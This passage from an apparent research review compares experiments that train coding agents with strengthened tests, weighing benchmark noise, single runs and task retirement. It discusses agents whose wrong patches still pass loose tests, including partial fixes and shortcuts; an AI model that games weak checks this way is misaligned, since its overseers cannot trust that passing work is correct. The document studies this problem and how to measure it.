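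Liu and colleagues trained agents on either 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit or 7,500 that mostly had not, and the agents trained on the first set scored higher at all five checkpoints. About 9% of the tasks in the second set were acceptable, compared with 42% in the pool they came from. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much a developer would gain by filtering an ordinary collection.

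### Why the benchmarks could not show fewer wrong patches

For the last set in the table, the SWE-Gym team turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests. These covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of the model's passing patches. Scores were 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro V2 than with the audited set alone. Neither change means much, since the three runs with the new tests ranged from 54.9% to 61.6% on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

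The benchmark scores could not have shown a drop in false positives, because the benchmarks' own tests also pass wrong patches. Suppose an agent passes 63 of 100 tasks, but 12 of the passing patches are wrong. If training with stronger tests teaches it to solve four of those 12 tasks correctly, the number of correct patches rises from 51 to 55, but the score stays at 63. Scoring the same patches with strengthened tests, such as those from SWE-ABS, would show the difference.

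The training records offer more direct evidence, and they also suggest that the agent changed very little. On the 143 tasks with new tests, its reward was about 13 points lower than without them. But the reward fell by about as much when the team used those tests to rescore patches from runs that had never used them. In the two runs the team could compare, training with the new tests made the agent only 0.4 and 1.8 points more likely to pass them. When the agent trained without the new tests, the share of its passing patches on those tasks that they would have rejected stayed at about 19% throughout. The suspect share stayed similarly flat in Zhang's experiment.

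### A reported gain from stronger tests

*Arctic-SWE* reports a clear benefit from stronger tests. Liu and colleagues had an agent strengthen the tests they had classed as too loose. Each new check had to follow from the issue or the project's established behaviour. The reference patch had to pass the new suite, and the unrepaired program had to fail it. Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones.

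The copy trained with stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every step compared. It reached 59.1% at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. Both copies were scored with the benchmark's ordinary tests, so the gain shows that the first copy passed more tasks, but not whether it wrote fewer wrong patches that pass.

The two experiments on stronger tests differ in several ways that could explain their results:

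| | SWE-Gym-Verified | *Arctic-SWE* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Training tasks | 512 | 4,889 |
| Tasks with stronger tests | 143 | All 4,889 |
| What the new tests target | Damage to behaviour that already worked | Partial fixes and shortcuts |
| Steps | 80 | At least 350 |
| Runs per set | 3 | 1 |
| Effect on SWE-bench Verified | −0.1 points | At least +3.6 points at step 200 |

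*Arctic-SWE* tested a much larger change, so a larger effect is plausible. Its training program also stopped using a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of tasks when training with the original tests and 29.0% when training with the stronger ones. Some of the extra retirements were probably premature, because some of the eight passing patches were wrong. Stronger tests may have helped partly by keeping useful tasks in training, a benefit that a program without this rule would not get.

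The gain was measured with a single run of each kind. In the SWE-Gym study, three runs on the same original tasks scored between 58.1% and 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a spread of 4.2 points, which is larger than *Arctic-SWE*'s 3.6-point gain. The lead at every step makes chance a less likely explanation, but successive scores from one run are not independent. Liu and colleagues also didn't check before training that the new tests reject specific wrong patches that the old tests pass. They added that check later and have run it on 20 tasks.

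Zhang's result doesn't rule out a benefit here. Only 77 of the 250 problems in Zhang's experiment had tests known to be weak, whereas Liu and colleagues chose all their tasks because the tests were too loose.
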